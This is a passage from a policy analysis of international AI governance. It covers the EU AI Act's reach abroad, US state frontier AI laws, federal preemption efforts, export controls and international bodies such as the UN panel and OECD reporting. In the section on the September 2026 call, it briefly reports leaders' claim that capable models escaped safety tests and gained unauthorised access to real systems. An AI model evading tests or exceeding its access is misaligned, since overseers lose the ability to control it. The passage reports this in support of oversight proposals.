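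The two agree that a measure trained into the model will probably affect users outside the EU too, but they differ over how much of the EU regime works this way. That depends on the duty. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw in its model during an evaluation for the EU and fixes it by retraining, it will probably fix it for everyone. Securing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, also protects all users, since a thief who copies them from one data centre has the whole model. But a developer can send its evaluation report and any reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without sharing them with anyone else.

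Iradukunda's argument therefore seems right about the product, and Christoph's seems right about the information. A hospital in Nairobi may benefit from a safer model while Kenyan officials receive none of the evidence that it is safer. To get that evidence, the officials would still need their own reporting law or an arrangement with the AI Office.

Standardising EU documentation could lower the cost of using it in other countries. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators could also use. He proposes that the AI Office standardise its evaluation summaries, so that each states which version of the model an evaluator tested, how much access the evaluator had and which hazards the tests covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the same test met its own needs.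 In his invented example, supplying the report elsewhere might then cost €500,000 instead of €4 million, which is less than the €1 million cost of keeping two sets of documentation.

This would work best in countries that import AI. Christoph concedes that governments with industrial ambitions may prefer their own assurance systems, even at higher cost, because they want to develop local evaluators. According to Schwab and colleagues, he also warns that companies without clear guidance will build temporary compliance systems based on their own interpretation of the rules. Those systems tend to become entrenched and expensive to merge, so a common format will be harder to introduce in 2028 than it was in 2026.

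### Evasion and extended jurisdiction

The inequality assumes that a company cannot avoid the strict rule while still selling to customers in the strict market. Lancieri and colleagues use a three-step game to describe how governments try to prevent such avoidance. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while serving the same customers. If they evade it, the government either tolerates this or extends its law to conduct outside its borders.

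Google evaded EU copyright law by scanning the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence. EU law did not reach the scanning, even though Europeans could use the service. Microsoft won a US appeals court ruling that it did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe, but Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere in the world.

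The AI Act had extended jurisdiction from the start, since it can apply to a provider anywhere if the provider's system affects the EU market. Lancieri and colleagues still see a gap. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training in another country, which gives developers some reason to train outside Europe.

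When several governments extend their laws abroad at once, companies face conflicting duties. The result can be many coexisting local regimes, harmonisation by agreement, one government's rule prevailing everywhere, or fragmented markets. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation. Governments regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security and are unlikely to let a foreign regulator decide how their companies build AI. Some may also compete for developers by offering lighter rules, as Ireland did for technology companies within the EU.

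This forecast describes the US federal government's attitude well. Its main weakness is that the model treats each country as a single player, but American states have passed laws that the federal government opposes.

### What the EU would be exporting

Crum also doubts that the AI Act will have a strong Brussels Effect, but for more hopeful reasons. Privacy and defamation were familiar legal problems before the internet, and the EU had settled ideas about them to export. With AI, regulators do not yet know which risks matter most or which measures work, so the AI Act prescribes procedures and leaves much of their content open. Crum expects regulators to watch one another's results and borrow selectively, with the EU learning from others as much as they learn from it. He calls this experimentalist governance, after the work of Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin.

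Crum adds that the AI market may not become as concentrated as the market for internet platforms. That point is weaker for frontier models because only a few companies build them, and a rule can become a de facto global standard once those companies adopt it. Crum also wrote in August 2025, when much of the Act had yet to be implemented, so his article is a prediction based on the Act's text and the nature of the market.

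Almada and Radu raised a different problem in 2024. As Crum summarises their argument, the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights but relies on the much narrower methods of product-safety law, which suit a faulty appliance better than a system that gradually undermines privacy or equal treatment. Countries that copied the Act would also copy this weakness, so a successful Brussels Effect could leave rights less well protected than the EU intended. On this view, the number of countries that adopt EU-style laws is a poor measure of whether the EU has achieved its aims.

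Few countries have followed the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the country that has followed it most closely, with Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Schwab and colleagues found that bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require AI providers to evaluate systems, assess systemic risks and report incidents, but none had become law by the end of July 2026.

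### How American states copied one another

Copying has gone further inside the United States. California's legislature passed an ambitious frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. The table draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, and on the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

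| Law | What it took over | What it changed | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | The idea of a written safety plan, from the vetoed SB 1047 | Dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down, and the duties on computing providers and auditors | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used an outside evaluator |
| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | The published safety framework and a focus on the largest developers | Added a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an oversight office; left out whistleblower protection | In the first version, but not the signed one, which has California's disclosure rule |
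| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | The scope, definitions and core duties of the other two | Added an independent audit of safety practices | Compulsory |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. By then California's law was finished and New York could adjust its own text. When she signed it, Hochul described the act as building on California's framework.

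New York and California both tried to require outside audits and gave up. The audit requirement in the first version of New York's RAISE Act met fierce opposition. California's bill initially had no such requirement. In June 2025, an expert report that Newsom had commissioned after vetoing an earlier bill supported outside evaluations. Legislators added an audit requirement in July, then removed it before the final vote. A Massachusetts bill copies the resulting compromise, while a Michigan bill would require audits. Legislators evidently found it easy to adopt a safety framework that most developers already had, but disagreed over whether to let outsiders check it.

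Illinois's decision could matter well beyond the state. A developer manages its safety practices centrally, so an audit for Illinois examines the practices behind the product everywhere. Keeping a separate, unaudited safety department for customers in Ohio would be very expensive. But the developer need not send the audit's findings to officials in states or countries that have no right to see them.

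The GW Regulatory Studies Center goes further and expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live. It compares this to companies' worldwide adoption of the GDPR. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* uses legal scholar Wenlong Li's phrase, the "New California Effect", for California's similar influence on AI and data rules. These expectations are plausible for safety practices, but for reports and disclosures, Christoph's objection applies to California's rules as much as to the EU's.

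### The federal attempt to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single, light national rule in place of state laws. It first tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years through a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1 in July 2025. That month, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award funding.

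In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and threatened to withhold federal money from states that had them. An executive order cannot override a state statute the way an act of Congress or a court ruling can. The GW Regulatory Studies Center nevertheless credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or withdraw legislation. California and New York kept their laws, and Illinois passed its own seven months after the order.

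In its National Policy Framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI models or holding developers liable when someone else misuses a model. States would keep control of consumer protection and their own purchasing. The legislation would remove most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do, because all three regulate developers.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act, which takes a different approach to the same goal. It would make the three states' approach federal law and override other state AI law. CAISI, the federal testing body, would receive reports on safety incidents and license independent organisations to audit large developers. Illinois's audit duty, which New York and California had dropped, would apply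 nationally.

By late July 2026 the Obernolte–Trahan bill was still a discussion draft, and Congress had not overridden the three state laws, which remained on the books. *Supplement to The Brussels Effect and AI* had predicted that federal AI rules would most likely follow state laws. That prediction looks right for the Obernolte–Trahan draft but wrong for the White House framework, which would end most state rules on developers without replacing them with comparable duties.

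### From company promise to statute

The duty at the centre of all three state laws began as a company practice. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies (20, by CSIS's count) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish such frameworks, to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The companies made these promises to the public and to the host governments, and no government committed to writing them into law.

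California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have similar duties. The EU's code of practice also asks for a framework. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies were already doing or had promised to do.

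Once a statute requires the practice, a developer can no longer quietly drop it. But the developer still writes the document and largely decides which tests to run and how much risk to accept, so two developers could both obey SB 53 with very different standards of caution.

Companies have also tried to influence what legislators copy. In 2025 Anthropic published a model transparency framework, which it recommended at state, federal or international level. CSIS was surprised that the framework omitted measures to protect a model's weights, which every other text in CSIS's comparison included. A developer may have good commercial reasons to support a law that requires what it already does. Such a law adds little to its work but requires competitors that have done less to catch up.

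CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Illinois's audit requirement is the main exception so far. Lobbying explains some of this. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto of SB 1047 partly to technology companies' warnings about the innovation race. Company practice helped legislators by showing that a safety framework was feasible, but it also helped opponents argue that anything stronger was unreasonable.

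### When the supplier's government closes the door

A government can also exert pressure when its companies make the product. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had given Mythos only a restricted release in April, after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help.

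The administration used compulsion to control foreign access but relied on cooperation for domestic releases. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had said it was considering an order under which models with serious security implications would go through a process to prove them safe before release. But the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. CAISI also reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

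The directive worked differently from the Brussels Effect, in which a company facing a strict EU rule can decide whether separate versions are worth the cost. An export ban requires the company to treat customers differently. CSIS describes the criterion as citizenship. Read literally, that would exclude a French engineer in San Francisco but not an American in Paris, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not be enough to comply.

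The ban of 12 June left foreign governments with less control over AI in their own countries than their statutes implied, although none of those statutes had changed. If the ban covered government testers, a foreign evaluation institute could no longer examine the models. A bank could lose a service it had built on one of them because of a decision in which its own regulator had no say. The EU's power to order a model off its market would also have much less effect on a developer whose government had already barred European customers.

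Schwab and colleagues point out that the AI middle powers cannot license or tax the companies that build the models they use. Even a brief cut-off gives these countries a reason to invest in models they control, rely on open-weight models, or bargain with Washington for guaranteed access. Some will also write rules that favour domestic suppliers. Pressure from a supplier can therefore increase the differences between national rules, as Lancieri and colleagues' model of fragmentation would predict.

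### Telling influence from coincidence

Dates, reused text, cross-references and drafters' own statements can help show where a rule came from. The duty to have a safety framework is a good case for trying all four, because it now appears on both sides of the Atlantic and supporters of several governments could claim credit for it.

Dates can rule out an influence. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, it already required a written "safety and security protocol". The Seoul commitments came three months later and the final EU code in July 2025, so neither was the origin of California's idea. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks predate all three, but an earlier date does not prove influence. The date of a signature can also mislead. New York's legislators passed their bill before California's became law, but the final version of New York's bill has California's rule on audits.

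Reused text is better evidence of influence than shared concerns, especially where the wording or number is arbitrary. Any legislature worried about biological weapons will mention them, but it has no inherent reason to set a threshold of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden used that figure in an executive order in October 2023, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in state bills to the order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU chose 10²⁵, a tenth as much. SB 53 also attaches its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and Schwab and colleagues report that neither term has a direct counterpart in EU law. SB 53's wording therefore suggests American sources, even though its basic duty resembles the European one.

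A law's cross-references show which sources its drafters considered. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The absence of a reference to a foreign law would be only weak evidence that drafters hadn't considered it, since American legislators seldom cite foreign laws even when they have read them.

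Hochul's remark about California is the clearest statement that one state's law influenced another's. For Illinois, the GW Regulatory Studies Center infers from how the three laws fit together that they appear to be intentionally coordinated, which is weaker evidence than a sponsor's admission. Such statements can also mislead, since a governor may mention another state's law to reassure business or omit it to claim the credit.

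California, New York, Illinois and the drafters of the EU code all adopted a document that the developer writes for itself, although they had several real alternatives. OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, SB 1047 included a shutdown requirement, and compulsory audits were available throughout. Legislatures working in isolation would probably have chosen different options, so the similarity suggests a common source, though coincidence is still possible.

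Two countries' AI rules can resemble each other because both draw on much older product safety law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds striking similarities between the draft Great American AI Act and the EU's AI Act, including safety checks before sale and reports of serious incidents. It places the American draft in the tradition of US consumer product safety law, while the EU statute follows Europe's standard template for product safety. Each legislature could have arrived at these similar provisions by adapting its own product law, without copying the other.

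The evidence best supports company practice as the common source of the safety-framework duty, followed by copying among the American states. There is little sign that EU market pressure led American states to adopt the duty, although it may affect how developers carry it out. If this is right, weakening the EU code would leave the duties in California, New York and Illinois largely intact. But if developers weakened their own frameworks, all of these rules would provide less protection, even if their text stayed the same.

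## Tasks given to international bodies

A government that copies another country's AI statute may still lack staff who understand the models, and it does not receive the evidence that developers send to the other country's officials. A government that lacks both can ask an international body to do some of the work.

A government that delegates a task to an international body gains expertise it could not afford alone. Twenty small countries, for example, could jointly pay for a testing laboratory that none of them could staff by itself. Delegation also adds credibility. Other governments have little reason to believe a promise to disclose embarrassing incidents, but they have more reason if companies report directly to an outside body. Rivals can also gain a neutral monitor. China and the United States are unlikely to accept each other's inspectors in their laboratories, but each might tolerate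 inspectors from a third country.

Governments that give a task to an international body lose some control over what it finds, publishes or decides. They usually limit the loss by keeping the mandate narrow, controlling the budget and reserving the right to leave. These protections also reduce the benefits of delegating the task. For example, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which makes the findings hard to disown later but also lets them soften the wording.

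### Six tasks a body can hold

How much control a government loses depends on the task. In an invented case, a model on sale in thirty countries helps criminals shut down a port, and every government wants to know whether its own ports are at risk. International bodies could help in six ways:

- **Establishing facts.** A panel reviews the research and tells governments how well current models can carry out such attacks.
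- **Collecting reports.** A registry gathers accounts of similar incidents. It knows only what governments or companies send it.
- **Writing standards.** A committee specifies how to test a model for this ability, and each country decides whether to make its companies use the test.
- **Interpreting rules.** A council decides whether the developer's safeguards were "appropriate" under a shared text. A government may have signed the text expecting to decide that for itself.
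- **Inspecting.** Inspectors examine the model, or the developer's offices and data centres, and no longer have to rely on what the company tells them.
- **Punishing.** A tribunal fines the developer, or penalises the country that failed to supervise it.

The later tasks generally take more control away from governments, though a published finding that a model is dangerous could harm its developer more than a small fine would.

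The phrase "an IAEA for AI" does not specify which of these tasks the new body would be given. The IAEA collects governments' reports on their nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them. If it finds a breach, its board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose sanctions itself.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and report every year. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

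The United States objected even to this modest task. The Assembly approved the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the panel. The panel needs their help because it cannot demand unpublished test results, and companies and evaluation institutes hold much of the best evidence about frontier models.

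The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all UN members, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments can discuss the panel's findings there and compare their rules, but the Dialogue cannot require them to change anything. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* describes the UN's work on AI in general as coordination and discussion without binding rules.

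The Dialogue's advantage is its broad membership. Most countries have no evaluation institute and no place in the network of institutes, so the UN is one of the few forums where they can question the countries that develop frontier models.

### Company reports to the OECD

In 2023 the G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models before release and reporting on their limitations. It is voluntary, and at first there was no regular way to find out what the companies that endorsed it were doing.

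The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, among other subjects. The OECD then publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

Because companies answer the same questions, vague answers are easier to notice, as when one company names its outside evaluators and another writes only that it values independent testing. But the OECD cannot require a company to reply, and it cannot inspect company records or penalise false answers. Companies also know that customers and competitors will read their answers, so they have good reason to say more about their policies than about their failures.

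The framework collects descriptions of company practice, not records of incidents. The OECD separately published a common format for describing AI incidents in 2025, but governments are not required to use it.

### ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, and company engineers do much of the drafting. A draft generally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. A country can therefore be outvoted, unlike in a body that works by consensus.

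The best-known result is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Independent certifiers can check whether an organisation follows the standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so developers largely decide how much risk to accept, as they do under SB 53.

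ISO and IEC cannot make anyone use their standards. A standard gains force when a statute or contract refers to it, or through trade law. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards. It is unclear how far these rules apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

ISO also usually takes about three years to write a standard, during which developers may replace their models several times. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and warns that companies do not know which ones to follow. Standards bodies would help more by agreeing on a few tests for severe risks than by writing more standards.

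### A binding treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, requires parties to make sure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the signatories include the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan.

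The Convention can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it and so agree to be bound. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reports that only the EU had deposited its ratification in September 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications had to come from members. The treaty also requires a wait of at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it could not enter into force before January 2027.

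Jimoh calls the Convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a binding treaty in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments can claim credit for supporting the first AI treaty without changing their laws. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it can end this duty by announcing that it will not join.

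Once the Convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how parties carry it out. The Conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, but its regular recommendations could gradually narrow the freedom governments now have to decide for themselves what the treaty's broad principles mean. Portfolio presents this prospect as one possible reason ratification has been slow. The other possible reason is ordinary domestic procedure, since ratification may require a vote in parliament, a legal review and sometimes new legislation.

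Even if enough signatories ratified it, the Convention would do little about frontier models in particular. It sets no compute threshold and does not require testing for severe risks, and parties have considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

### China's proposed organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters provisionally planned for Shanghai. An opinion piece in TRT World the following month described its aims as equal access to AI, closer cross-border collaboration, and fewer obstacles such as hardware restrictions and limits on talent exchanges. In October 2026, the Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* still described the organisation as a Chinese proposal and said that many developing countries find the offer attractive.

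These aims concern distributing AI more than supervising the companies that build it. A government that cannot buy enough chips may value help with access more than a safety standard. The plan also serves China's interests, because the hardware restrictions it criticises include American export controls on advanced chips. An international body would have difficulty monitoring Chinese developers neutrally if China hosted it and supplied its members with models and equipment.

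### How much authority the bodies have

The table applies Abbott and colleagues' three measures to these bodies.

| Body or instrument | Task | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Establishing facts | None | Low; it reviews evidence and prescribes nothing | Low; it reaches its own findings but cannot demand data |
| Global Dialogue | Hosting discussion | None | Low | Almost none |
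| OECD reporting framework | Collecting company reports | None; companies volunteer | Moderate; fixed questions but open answers | Low; the OECD publishes answers but does not audit them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Setting a management standard | None until a law or contract requires it | Moderate; detailed on process, no limit on risk | Moderate; a committee writes the standard and certifiers check compliance |
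| Council of Europe Convention | Interpreting and monitoring a treaty | High for parties, but not in force in September 2026 | Low; broad principles | Low to moderate; its Conference will interpret but not punish |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed: widening access and cooperation | No grade for a proposal | No grade | No grade |

None of these bodies can inspect or fine a developer, unlike the European Commission, whose powers come from EU law and cover only the EU market.

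### The September 2026 call for control

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre tried to go further on 21 September 2026, when they launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Asianet Newsable lists 18 other countries that endorsed it, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries in all. The call remained open to others.

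The signatories say that capable models have recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control. They ask companies to test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass agreed levels of capability.

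Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text, however, only calls on governments to "explore" the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency or testing regime, and does not define the capability levels that would trigger a meeting. The call also does not ask for slower development, and Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that the signatories reject a slowdown.

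The most important governments did not sign. Stanciuc names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Diario de Pernambuco adds Italy, and Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* adds South Korea. Their reasons probably differ. Britain may prefer to lead its own process, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

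### The American case against a global regulator

The United States refused on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had rejected global governance in New Delhi and did so again at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Earlier in that meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had urged governments to cooperate on the risks.

Kratsios argued mainly from democratic authority, saying that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI on their behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He supported international dialogue but said it must not "drift towards global governance", as News' *US totally rejects any attempt to control superintelligence* (2026) reports.

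He also argued that a new body was unnecessary. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he listed work the government was already doing, including testing new capabilities with developers, coordinating fixes for software vulnerabilities and clarifying how existing law applies to harmful uses. In February he had said that AI could not deliver its benefits under bureaucracies and centralised control, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

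The administration has another form of cooperation in mind. At a summit in Washington in June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a declaration on AI opportunity and promoted what he called "innovation sovereignty". Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes this as partnerships among free-market economies in which governments treat AI mainly as a source of growth.

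The argument from democratic authority is a serious objection to a body that could fine an American developer or order it to stop training a model, because that body would take decisions away from officials whom American voters can remove. The objection is weaker against a body that only collects reports or writes tests, because Congress would still decide what to do with them.

Advising countries to regulate for themselves is also less helpful for everyone else, because one country can cut off the information that the others need to do so. The Kenyan parliament can pass any AI law, but the developers and most of the evidence are abroad. Even Britain, which has one of the best evaluation institutes, AISI, depends on Washington for access to American models. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had blocked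 American laboratories from giving AISI early access to their models for safety testing, and lifted the block only on 11 October.

### What gains most from international rules

Some AI problems don't need an international body. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assesses nine policy areas against the same four reasons for coordination that Bengio and colleagues give, including cross-border harm and regulatory arbitrage.

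The paper finds strong benefits for content provenance (records of where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols and oversight of companies that provide computing power. It finds lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

Incident monitoring is the simplest example of a task that benefits from an international body. If a flaw in a model causes one serious failure a year in each of thirty countries, each national regulator sees a single odd case and may blame user error. A shared registry would show thirty similar failures that probably have a common cause. Local regulators may well understand bias better than an international one, however, because the groups at risk and the legal meaning of discrimination vary from country to country.

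These findings support international action, but they do not show whether governments should delegate authority. Evaluation institutes already compare their methods without giving up any authority, and governments could exchange incident reports the same way. The case for delegation is strongest where a government has a reason to cheat or withhold information. For example, a government may not want to report an accident that its country's leading AI company caused abroad. A registry that receives reports directly from companies does not depend on that government's willingness to share them. For the same reason, an independent evaluator with guaranteed access would be more useful to foreign governments than one whose access could end after a trade dispute.

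### Speed

The UN has made slow progress on rules for cybersecurity. According to a column in The Indian Express, a group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. The next round of talks deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war, and the UN then ran two rival processes, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. They have now been replaced by a permanent forum, which also makes no binding rules. The column concludes that AI cannot wait for a process like this, but it credits the norms with creating habits of consultation and a common language.

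Governments are already missing similar deadlines for AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to put "red lines" for AI in place by the end of 2026. A year later, the Finnish–Norwegian call left the thresholds to future negotiations.

Treaties are also hard to correct once they are in force. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal study of rules that rely on poor proxies for their purpose, gives an example from the Cold War. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would not break the treaty because it would enter an orbital path but come down before completing an orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a better-worded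 ban until 1979. A treaty that defined frontier AI by today's training methods could develop a similar loophole much faster.

Delegation can solve part of this problem. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratifying a new agreement. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can decide for everyone. An AI body could update a compute threshold or a list of required tests in the same way. But this faster process would worsen the sovereignty problem, because a government could be bound by a threshold it had voted against, which is what the United States objects to.

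### Verification

Checking compliance would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. The TRT World piece argues that warheads and missiles were large, hard to hide and easy to count, whereas developers can train models in secret, copy them anywhere and build them into civilian products. An effective inspection regime would need more digital surveillance than any major power would accept. If inspectors could not detect violations, each government would have a strong incentive to cheat before its rivals did.

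This argument is persuasive for small models and copies of existing ones, but less so for training at the frontier. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so their data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could probably find the building, but they would have more trouble working out what the chips inside were doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions. To tell the difference, they would need access to the operator's records or to monitoring equipment on the chips, and companies would fear that this could expose their secrets.

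A body would need this kind of access only if its task was inspection. The Indian Express column proposes a layered system that reserves IAEA-style verification, based on monitoring computing power, for the most capable models. The other layers would be binding national laws where the developers operate, agreed thresholds that trigger tests before release, compulsory reporting of incidents across borders, and a scientific panel. The column also argues that China must take part, partly because developers in Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on its open-weight models. A system limited to Western companies would leave those models out and might encourage China to create a rival system.

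In October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant incidents. They want developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Even if he is right, technical standards and incident registries, both of which aviation uses, are good at reducing such failures.

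Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if that is true for Europe, regulators elsewhere have no right to the reports that developers send to the EU.

Running a registry of serious incidents is the most promising task to delegate next. It would bring one of the largest benefits, require no inspectors, and leave each government free to decide how to respond. The countries behind the September call could start a registry without the United States or China. Each would require developers that sell in its market to report these incidents, and would pass the reports to a common office. Few developers would give up customers in Germany, Canada and Australia to avoid the reporting requirement.

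Such a registry would work best for products already on sale. It could easily miss an accident during a test in California or Hangzhou, or one involving a model the developer uses only in-house. The American and Chinese governments are best placed to demand reports of such accidents, but their own incident channel does not yet oblige either government to share what it learns.

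## The European Union as a case of binding delegation

The European Commission can order a developer to open a model for testing, and it can take the model off the European market and fine the company. The EU's 27 member states gave it these powers through a binding statute, the AI Act, and it has been able to use them on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The UN panel and the OECD, by contrast, depend on companies choosing to cooperate.

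### Where the authority comes from

Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American’s Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the EU is not a sovereign state and has only the powers that its members confer on it by treaty. The AI Act rests on one of these, the power to regulate the internal market. Ministers from the member states and a directly elected Parliament passed the Act as a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies directly. Under a directive, each country would have had to write its own AI statute. The EU had tried a directive for data protection, but the national versions differed so much that it replaced them with the GDPR.

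The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but the Act gives individuals no right of redress of their own, so enforcement against a model developer depends heavily on the Commission's willingness to act.

The Commission can also amend parts of the Act, including the compute threshold, without a full round of legislation, although Parliament or the ministers can block a change. This avoids the slow renegotiation that a treaty would need.

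### One model under the Act

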